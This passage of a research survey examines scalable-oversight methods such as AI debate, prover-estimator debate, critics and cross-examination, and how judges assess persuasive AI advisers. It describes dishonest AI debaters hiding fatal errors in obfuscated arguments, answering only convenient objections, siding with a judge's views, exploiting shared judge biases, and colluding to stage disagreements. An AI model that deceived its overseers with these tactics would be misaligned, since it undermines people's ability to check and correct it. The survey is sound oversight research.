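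The limit helps judges much less when they cannot solve the problem. On programming tasks, having the judge answer first widened the gap between approval and accuracy for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, and narrowed it for the larger ones. The students in Jones and colleagues' study did no better than guessing, so answering first would have given them little protection. The method also needs answers that the judge can compare exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

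People might still adapt it by writing down their own objections before reading the ones an adviser has chosen to answer. A judge who had written "What about letter 9?" would have seen that "Bob" never answered it. Zhou did not test this, and it would not help with an objection the judge could not have thought of.

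## Formal results on judges with limited knowledge

A judge who could not have thought of the decisive objection needs a procedure that reveals it. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about which procedures do this. The theorems use simplified models of judges, so they show what a procedure could achieve if its assumptions held. They do not establish how often people meet those assumptions.

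### Assuming the worst about silence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a buyer who depends on a seller for information. The seller may leave things out but cannot lie, perhaps because the law punishes false statements.

Suppose an inspector scores used cars from 1 to 4, with each score equally common, and each seller decides whether to show the score. If buyers treated a hidden score as average (2.5), sellers with a 3 or a 4 would show theirs. Hidden scores would then average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would show theirs too. Only the 1s would stay hidden, so buyers would be right to assume that any hidden score is a 1.

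A judge could treat an AI adviser the same way by listing the objections that matter and counting any unanswered one as fatal. An adviser who answered nine objections and skipped the tenth would gain nothing from the nine. This is an extreme version of the inference from silence in the earlier Bayesian example, and it has the same limits. The ban on lying also matters, because an adviser can answer an objection with a reply that is false or, like the one about the telephone wire, true but inadequate.

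Milgrom and Roberts also considered a naive judge, who believes what people show and never wonders what they left out. This judge can still decide correctly if informed parties compete, provided that for any wrong decision the judge leans towards, at least one party prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it. For example, a rival dealer who knows the hidden score would show it to the buyer. The result favours debate over consultancy, as long as the opponent has the missing fact.

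### Making a missing reply informative

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked what rules a judge should set when there is no time to hear everything. In their example, five facts bear on a decision, and each is equally likely to favour either side. The side favoured by at least three facts should win. Both speakers know all five facts, but the judge knows none and can hear only two. Each speaker can present only facts that favour their own side.

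There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If a single speaker could win by showing any two favourable facts, the judge would be wrong in all ten combinations where the speaker has exactly two. A better rule puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requires two favourable facts from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts can always find such a pair, but a speaker with exactly two can do so in only four of the ten combinations, so restricting the speaker's choice of evidence reduces the judge's mistakes from ten to four.

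Adding an opponent reduces the mistakes to three. The first speaker shows one fact, and the second speaker wins only by replying with a fact that the rules accept as an answer to it:

| First speaker shows | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

The first speaker wrongly wins with only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and wrongly loses with only facts 1, 3 and 5. The right side wins in the other 29 combinations.

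If the first speaker shows fact 1, the second must reply with fact 2. A second speaker who replies with fact 4 loses, although facts 2 and 4 count equally, because the judge infers that fact 2 favours the first speaker. Under rules like these, a speaker who answered many other objections would still lose for failing to answer the required one. But whoever writes the rules has to know which five facts matter, and a judge outside their field may not know.

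### Leading the judge to one step

Computer scientists have studied cases where the whole argument is too long or difficult for the judge to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) illustrate their solution with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

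The possible objections and replies form a branching tree, and a debate follows one branch. If both speakers always choose the most damaging reply, that branch is evidence about the rest of the tree.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the numbers up to 50 and those above, so at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits the count for that half in the same way, and they repeat this. After about seven splits they reach a single number, such as 87, that Alice has counted as a prime. The judge only has to notice that 87 is 3 × 29. For a range of a million numbers, about 20 splits would be enough.

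Irving and colleagues compare debates to classes of computational problem. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 mean that the judge accepts answer *x* to question *q* after hearing objection *y*. In a two-turn debate, the first speaker wins by finding an answer that survives every objection:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Irving and colleagues do not discuss preemptive rebuttal, but their notation shows how it differs. The speaker chooses the objection as well as the answer, so the answer has to survive only one:

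∃*x* ∃*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Adding a preemptive rebuttal doesn't make consultancy a harder test, because the speaker could combine *x* and *y* into one longer message. Both versions belong to the complexity class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a judge can check efficiently once someone supplies them. Each further turn by an opponent allows a potentially larger class. With enough turns, debate reaches PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

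In competitive debating, teams lose credit for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues want a single demonstrated flaw to be enough to win, even against a speaker who made several arguments. Under that rule, a speaker who had answered 20 objections would lose to an opponent who showed that the twenty-first was decisive. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may not follow the rule and may keep believing an emotionally convincing argument after the opponent has shown that a different one is misleading.

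The method also depends on the opponent finding the flaw. Bob can count the primes up to 100, but if the numbers are hundreds of digits long, he may have no practical way to tell which half of the range Alice got wrong. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues treat their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as one that experiments have to test.

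### An error that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side knew how to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a speaker wants to defend a false conclusion, *F*. The speaker picks a statement, *A*, that neither side can settle, and claims first that *A* is true and second that if *A* is true, then *F* is true. If *A* is true, the second claim is false because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic. The opponent knows that one of the claims is wrong but cannot say which.

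The speaker can defend each claim with two more claims of the same kind. Every round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so an opponent who challenges one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

Suppose the speaker satisfactorily answers challenges to 100 different claims, chosen at random. An honest argument of the same length, with no errors, would always survive this, and the dishonest one would survive about 90% of the time. A judge who began 50% confident that the argument was honest should therefore rise only to about 53%, even though the speaker did not choose which claims were challenged.

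A real example would be a false claim that a very large number is prime. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest speaker can split the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both sides know that at least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and factoring is hard enough that encryption relies on it.

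Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the honest side might persuade the judge that the test is much easier to check than the search for factors. They found no such giveaway in the dishonest arguments they wrote for physics problems. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. Whichever steps the judge checks, the honest argument will always pass and the dishonest one nearly always will. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument is suspicious but be unable to justify this to a judge without that experience.

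An omitted objection is easier to fix than an obfuscated argument because the opponent can give a more specific reply. Barnes and Christiano noticed that debaters could mislead with claims that were all true, so they added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported better. In a debate about the Great Wall, an opponent could use this question to explain that the wall's length doesn't matter if it is too narrow to see.

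Another remedy is to make the speaker write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under such rules, the side with the right answer can expect a larger reward even when its computing time is limited. For a computer program, the speaker would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This is preemptive rebuttal in which the speaker cannot choose the objections. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

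### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, does not have to find the error and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability of each possible answer being right.
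2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program picks true or false for each smaller claim at random, according to these probabilities, and works out whether the larger claim would follow. The prover gains or loses reward depending on whether this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted.
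5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and this verdict replaces the random result.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, then gives the smaller claims probabilities that imply only 50%. Before scaling, the prover gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average if it said 90% was too high, and loses the same amount if it said 90% was too low. The scale increases each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a bad estimate can recover its earlier losses.

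Suppose a dishonest prover divides a claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator is off by only about one point. In the older kind of debate, the prover would probably win because the opponent could not point to the error.

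Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average reward in this kind of debate. With *d* levels of division, an honest prover can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. For any prover, some estimator limits the reward to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. That estimator may need more computing power than the prover, and the computing power it needs rises so steeply with the number of parts per round that the prover has to use only a few parts.

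The first guarantee requires the prover to know the right answer to every smaller question. It also requires a stable argument, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with ten essential steps has a *ρ* of 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. Mathematical proofs often have this structure. An honest prover that can find only fragile arguments may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their procedure cannot distinguish a true fragile argument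 from a false one.

A prover gets no special credit for answering many objections, and the estimator can doubt a claim without naming the decisive objection. However, the theorem assumes a fixed rule for deciding whether the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, and ordinary arguments have no such rule. A prover could divide the claim about the Great Wall into "the wall is very long" and "people can see long, thin lines at a distance". Both parts deserve high probabilities, but someone would still have to notice that they do not establish the conclusion, because neither takes into account how far away the Moon is.

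The theorem also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. An early version defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error. The guarantees concern average rewards, so they do not ensure a correct verdict in every debate.

### Training models to play it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate using multiple-choice questions about long passages. They began with a Llama model of about one billion parameters for each role. More advanced models judged the simplest claims in place of people.

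The training had little effect. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger one, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that a good strategy can exist even if training cannot find it. They argue that model size alone does not explain the failure, though they list small models and short debates among the study's limitations. Their estimator learned from a judge's verdict on every smaller claim, whereas the original procedure needs a verdict only at the end. They did not test arguments with deliberately hidden errors. The experiment shows that the theorem does not guarantee successful training, but it remains unknown whether capable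 models could learn the game and whether the game would then expose obfuscated arguments.

### Mistakes that judges share

Prover-estimator debate still relies on a person to judge the last claim. If people make the same mistake about a certain kind of claim, debaters can steer the debate towards claims of that kind. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, identifies such errors as a weak point of debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind in an experiment with 369 people. Rhetorical changes, such as added jargon or length, moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

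Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes, as a partial remedy, that a jury oversee each debate. As with the human panels described earlier, voting helps when members' errors are fairly independent. If members share a bias, voting can make the verdict less accurate.

Suppose each juror is right 90% of the time on most claims but only 20% of the time on claims in a blind spot, and that jurors' errors on any one claim are otherwise independent. Five jurors vote:

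| Type of claim | One juror right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| No juror has a blind spot | 90% | 99% |
| One juror has a blind spot | 20% or 90% | 96% |
| All five have the same blind spot | 20% | 6% |

The average juror could look reliable if claims in jurors' blind spot were rare, but debaters who knew about the blind spot would make such claims often. A larger jury would give little protection against a speaker who leaves out an objection that hardly anyone would think of. An opponent could raise the objection, but that may not help if the jurors all misunderstand it in the same way.

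Replacing people with AI judges does not avoid the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that these judges often share training data and model families, so their errors may not be independent. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

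### A checker who makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes makes mistakes while checking its answers. They ask how many checks are enough to justify accepting a claim.

A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, no matter how the system replies. The judge begins with a score of 1. Passing a check doubles the score if a false claim would pass it at most half the time. The judge accepts the claim once the score reaches a fixed threshold, and a failed check ends the review. With a threshold of 20, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, and a claim must pass five of these checks to be accepted.

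Mistakes by the judge make each check less informative. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the judge performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*, the false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 50% and *c* at 90%, this is 55%, so it takes six independent checks instead of five to guarantee that a false claim has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. True claims are also more likely to be rejected, because each extra check gives the system another chance to answer badly and the judge another chance to make a mistake.

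Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a judge to check the product of two large tables of numbers. The judge can multiply the tables directly or run five quick random tests that each catch a wrong product at least half the time. With the same total effort, and assumed figures for how demanding each task is, the judge could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time by multiplying directly, compared with 3.3% using the quick tests. This advantage depends on the assumed figures, and if direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet the 5% target.

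Smaller checks are not always more efficient. In another of their examples, an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking requirements drawn at random from a complete list. If there are 20 requirements and one fails, each draw has a 5% chance of finding it. Passing a check multiplies the score by only 20/19, so the schedule would need to pass 59 checks to reach the threshold. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker.

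An objection the speaker has chosen to answer adds nothing to the score, just as in the earlier survival calculation. The speaker can also influence which questions the judge asks next. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the judge follow up suspicions as long as some checks are still drawn at random from the complete list, with a probability fixed in advance, so that the guarantee can rest on those random checks alone.

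The experiments tested only a related procedure, with AI models in both roles. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

A judge facing a persuasive adviser may struggle most with producing a complete list of requirements to check. The organiser can write one without knowing whether the schedule works, because the sessions, speakers and rooms determine what to check. But a judge who knows nothing about vision or the distance to the Moon cannot write one for the claim about the Great Wall. If the list omits the decisive requirement, no random draw will test it, and the limit on false acceptances no longer holds.

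## Experiments that compare judging procedures

A judge who cannot list the important objections has to get them from someone other than the speaker. Researchers have compared procedures that give the speaker less control over the objections, mostly using questions with known answers. None of these experiments randomly added or removed preemptive rebuttal, so they provide only indirect evidence about its effects.

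Most of the judges were AI models, which may not react as people do. When Carro and colleagues gave debates to both people and models in 2026, people became more accurate, but the effect on models varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

### An independent critic

If speakers answer only the objections that suit them, the obvious remedy is to let someone else choose the objections. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming, logic and mathematics problems. One AI model proposed a solution. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

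Elasky and colleagues showed judges a solution alone, with the proposer's defence, with one critique, or with a full debate in which the proposer and critic also rebutted each other. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

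| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution alone | With defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
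| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The defence is the closest of these to preemptive rebuttal, because the proposer chose which objections, if any, to answer. On mathematics, reading the defence lowered all three judges' scores by 0.07 to 0.11. In transcripts from the less capable models, Elasky and colleagues found that a one-sided defence often led the judge to agree with wrong solutions. They did not record how much of each defence answered objections, so mere repetition or confidence could have had the same effect.

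One critique helped judges about as much as a full debate. In the three pairs that benefited in the original experiments, which covered programming and logic, judges who read only the critique reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The proposer's replies therefore seldom persuaded judges to approve a solution, right or wrong, that they would have rejected after reading only the critique. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that these judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones.

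Debate beat the defended solution in five of the eight comparisons and made no clear difference in the other three. In one of the five, the critic only undid the harm that the defence had done. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after a defence and 0.746 after a debate.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critique helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the two pairs that gained nothing on programming. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict after hearing only the proposer, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. Once a critic was added, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

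The judges that gained from debate did their own checking in at least 78% of their correct verdicts, but that figure leaves out the verdicts they got wrong. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it labelled correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from harder questions, since those are the ones that critics get wrong, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it.

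A person judging an expert-level answer would usually meet the first condition, because a capable critic will know more than they do. The second is harder to meet, because the person may not know enough to check the critic's claim.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject about equally often, which judges in consultancy rarely do. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure that scores random guessing as zero, and the five gains remained. The commenter also objected that the critic was not a real opponent, and Elasky and colleagues agreed. Their critic was free to endorse the solution and was not rewarded for winning, unlike the critics that learned to quibble in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs.

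### The most damaging of many critiques

A critic may raise a small flaw and miss the decisive one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether it helps to collect many critiques and use the most damaging one. For each question, AI models wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side drew several candidates at random and used whichever worked best on the judge.

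With *N* candidates and *n* draws, the chance of selecting the candidate ranked *r*th from the bottom is (*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*. With ten draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. This imitates the pressure of training without training a model.

Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. An ordinary critique reduced this judge hacking on both programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques did not measurably reduce it further.

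When the proposer replied to objections, the selected solutions were more accurate on programming and logic problems but less accurate on formal proofs, even though the judge approved more of the proofs. A reply can therefore mislead a judge even when a real critic chose the objection.

The method costs about $500 a question, and Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments, so noise could hide a small benefit from better critiques. The critics also had no private space to think, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge distrusted them, so a critic can lose even after finding the objection that the speaker avoided.

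These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs in 2026, in which using a ready-made critic was no better than using none. A likely explanation is that the solver in those runs kept learning and could adapt to the critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment selected from a fixed set of solutions.

### Two advisers who cannot reply

An opponent can help a judge by bringing new evidence and by answering the speaker. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these two benefits in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small Llama model to argue about stories that the judge could see only through checked quotations. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, and the final test had 433 questions.

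| Procedure | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser, who is right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An adviser for each answer, scored separately, with the scores then combined | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both advisers together, neither of whom has seen the other's argument | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, each replying after seeing the other's opening statement | 77% |

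Of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate, seven points come from the judge hearing an adviser for each answer. Replies account for at most the other two, and even those may reflect the debaters' different training. Debates with one turn each, which left no chance to reply, were as easy for the judge as debates with two turns each.

The judge did almost as well in double consultancy as in debate, even though any rebuttal in double consultancy is preemptive. The second adviser probably quoted much of what the first had left out, whether or not either anticipated the other's case.

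Training also changed how much evidence the models used. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while lone advisers quoted about 70% fewer, though the figure for advisers is uncertain. In the advisers' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. Without an opponent, an adviser could become more convincing while showing the judge less evidence. The judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved but did not rise as the lone advisers improved.

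Elasky and colleagues' results two years later support the finding that replies add little. But in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, a reply helped when the judge was weak and critics misquoted the solution, so replies may matter most when one side lies about what the other has said. Also, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters were small models that rarely refuted each other well, so skilled opponents might make better use of a second turn.

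### Letting the adviser choose its side

When researchers assign answers at random, a single adviser has to defend a false claim half the time. An adviser that can choose its answer will defend false claims less often, so it will have less need for misleading rebuttals. But when it chooses wrongly, it may answer objections just as confidently.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it chooses and an opponent has to argue for the other. They used nine sets of questions and four AI models as judges. With an opponent present, judges accepted the first debater's answer a little less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong.

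This did not always make them more accurate. On questions with a hidden source text, the adviser picked the right answer 88% of the time, and judges did better by hearing it alone. Accuracy can also stay the same while the number of mistaken approvals falls sharply. The following figures are invented, for an adviser who is right on 84 questions out of 100:

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy |
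|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone, judge accepts 95% of everything | 80 of 84 | 15 of 16 | 81% |
| With an opponent, judge accepts 85% of right answers and half the wrong ones | 71 of 84 | 8 of 16 | 79% |

If approval decides what a model learns, the second judge may be the better one, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues picked out the sessions in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly, rather than asking the model to choose a side to argue. A model told that it must persuade someone may be less likely to choose the answer it gives when asked directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, described the judge to each model before it chose, and made the judge's views conflict with the model's own. The models often switched to the judge's side, but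 they rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge.

These were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so nobody can say whether the switch made the judge less accurate. The danger for factual questions is that an adviser can pick the side its judge already favours, where it will face few objections from the judge and can choose to answer only those.

Another weakness of open debate is that the opponent must object even to a right answer. At Kenton's suggestion, Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the answer. A critic who is free to agree gives the judge some information just by disagreeing.

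### The last word

When debaters take turns, the first speaker can only guess what the second will say, while the second can reply to the first and also speaks last. In the 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues paired four AI models in every combination and ran 290 such debates for each pair, all judged by one AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of a pair's debates, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than half.

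In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that the order of speaking made no significant difference to accuracy. This can be true even if judges prefer the second speaker. If the speaker with the right answer goes second half the time, that preference leads judges to the right answer about as often as it leads them away from it, and average accuracy hardly changes. The preference would still be dangerous if a dishonest speaker could arrange to go last.

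To remove the advantage of going second, researchers usually have both debaters write at the same time, but then nobody can answer either closing statement. A debater could save a weak objection and a neat reply to it for the end, when the opponent can no longer point out what is missing.

### Cross-examining copies of a debater

Debaters can also evade objections after an opponent has raised them. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked questions of their own. Judges found it hard to remember which objections still needed a reply. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the truth.

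The researchers therefore replaced free discussion with stricter rules:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debaters accept or challenge the objections they receive. An objection that a debater accepts becomes part of that debater's argument.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections. The process repeats until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds.
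5. The judge decides the whole debate by who won the last round.

Under these rules, a speaker can still answer easy objections in advance, but this does not settle the objections an opponent raises. The rules do not fully solve the problem of selection, because when several objections are in dispute, someone has to choose which one to pursue. The researchers let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder.

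Short claims also created a new problem, because a dishonest debater could keep changing what the claims meant. The researchers added cross-examination to address this. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the reply. The copies cannot communicate, so they will contradict one another unless the opponent had already settled the details of the argument.

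In the Great Wall debate, the opponent could ask one copy how far away a telephone wire five millimetres thick would disappear from view. If it answers two kilometres, then by the same proportion an object would have to be almost a kilometre wide to be visible from the Moon. If another copy has said that a wall a few metres wide would be visible from there, the opponent can show the judge both answers. The opponent has to question only the reply about the wire, and the judge can use simple arithmetic to see that the two answers conflict.

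Developers can copy an AI system exactly, but experiments with people have to approximate this, for example with teams of two. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but this was a judgment from experience, because they had stopped making statistical comparisons in order to revise the rules faster. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

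The rules allow a debater to ask the same question roughly ten times and quote the most useful answer, so an honest debater could look inconsistent if its copies word their answers carelessly. Cross-examination also does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Advisers who try to agree

Another approach is to remove the reward for winning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two AI advisers with different answers to work out which was right. In each turn, both advisers identified the main point in dispute, stated how confident they were and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model then gave the final answer.

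The main tests used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one adviser had begun with the right answer. The averages were:

| Procedure | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers (double consultancy) | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two advisers' answers at random, which would give 50%. Always following the stronger adviser would give 64.6%, slightly better than disagreement resolution, though a judge might not know which adviser was stronger.

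Each objection in this procedure comes from an adviser who began with the opposite answer. Neither adviser has to win, so neither has a reason to choose an easy objection. However, the judge hardly took part. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 of 607 times. When the adviser with the correct answer gave in to the other, the judge almost always approved the mistake. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

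An agreement trap could be more convincing than an ordinary preemptive rebuttal because the judge sees someone raise an objection and then withdraw it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, but two dishonest advisers could stage a disagreement and then resolve it. This would amount to a preemptive rebuttal delivered by two advisers instead of one.

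Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With one pair of advisers, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points for stronger ones. On the hardest questions, with the same advisers, judges scored 35% to 44% after either kind of discussion and about 57% after reading two independent advisers.

Arnesen and colleagues had found debate slightly better than independent advisers. Their judge was trained on human verdicts and read short exchanges about a story, while the judges here were small general-purpose models that read five turns of expert argument. A confusing exchange may hurt a weak judge more than the replies help it.

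### When debaters are far ahead of the judge

AI debaters will improve faster than the people judging them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how debate results change with the abilities of AI debaters and judges. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time.

On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at making the judge choose wrongly. This is encouraging for debate, and it makes sense because a more skilled debater also faces a more skilled opponent. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions. On a fourth, greater ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

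Engels and colleagues then estimated how well debate would work in a chain, in which a trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which then judges the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they put the chance that every step succeeds at 51.7%, and it falls as the gap grows. Long chains are more likely to fail because the chances multiply, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed about 51% of the time.

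The estimate is a projection from curves fitted to existing models. It also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. If they cooperated to deceive the judge, an opponent's objection would be no better a test than one the speaker had chosen.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Weakness it addresses | Evidence | Judges | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent critic | Speaker chooses the objections | Debate helped in five of eight comparisons, and one critique did most of the work (Elasky and colleagues) | Models | Judge may repeat the critic's mistakes |
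| Most damaging of many critiques | Critic misses the main flaw | No measurable gain over one critique (Arcadia Alignment) | Models | False alarms discredit a real flaw |
| Two advisers who cannot reply | Judge hears only one side | 75% accuracy, against 68% with one adviser (Arnesen and colleagues) | Model | Nobody corrects false statements |
| Debate with replies | Misleading statements go unanswered | Better than one adviser in most human experiments, but replies add little with model judges | People and models | Long exchanges can confuse weak judges |
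| Adviser chooses its side | Adviser has to defend a false answer | Fewer wrong choices accepted if an opponent is present (Kenton and colleagues) | Models | Adviser may choose the side the judge favours |
| Simultaneous turns | Second speaker has an advantage | Second speaker favoured in five of six pairs when debaters took turns (Carro and colleagues) | Model | Nobody answers the closing statements |
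| Cross-examination of copies | Speaker evades questions or changes meaning | Researchers' own experience (Barnes and colleagues) | People | Flaw may be too hard to find |
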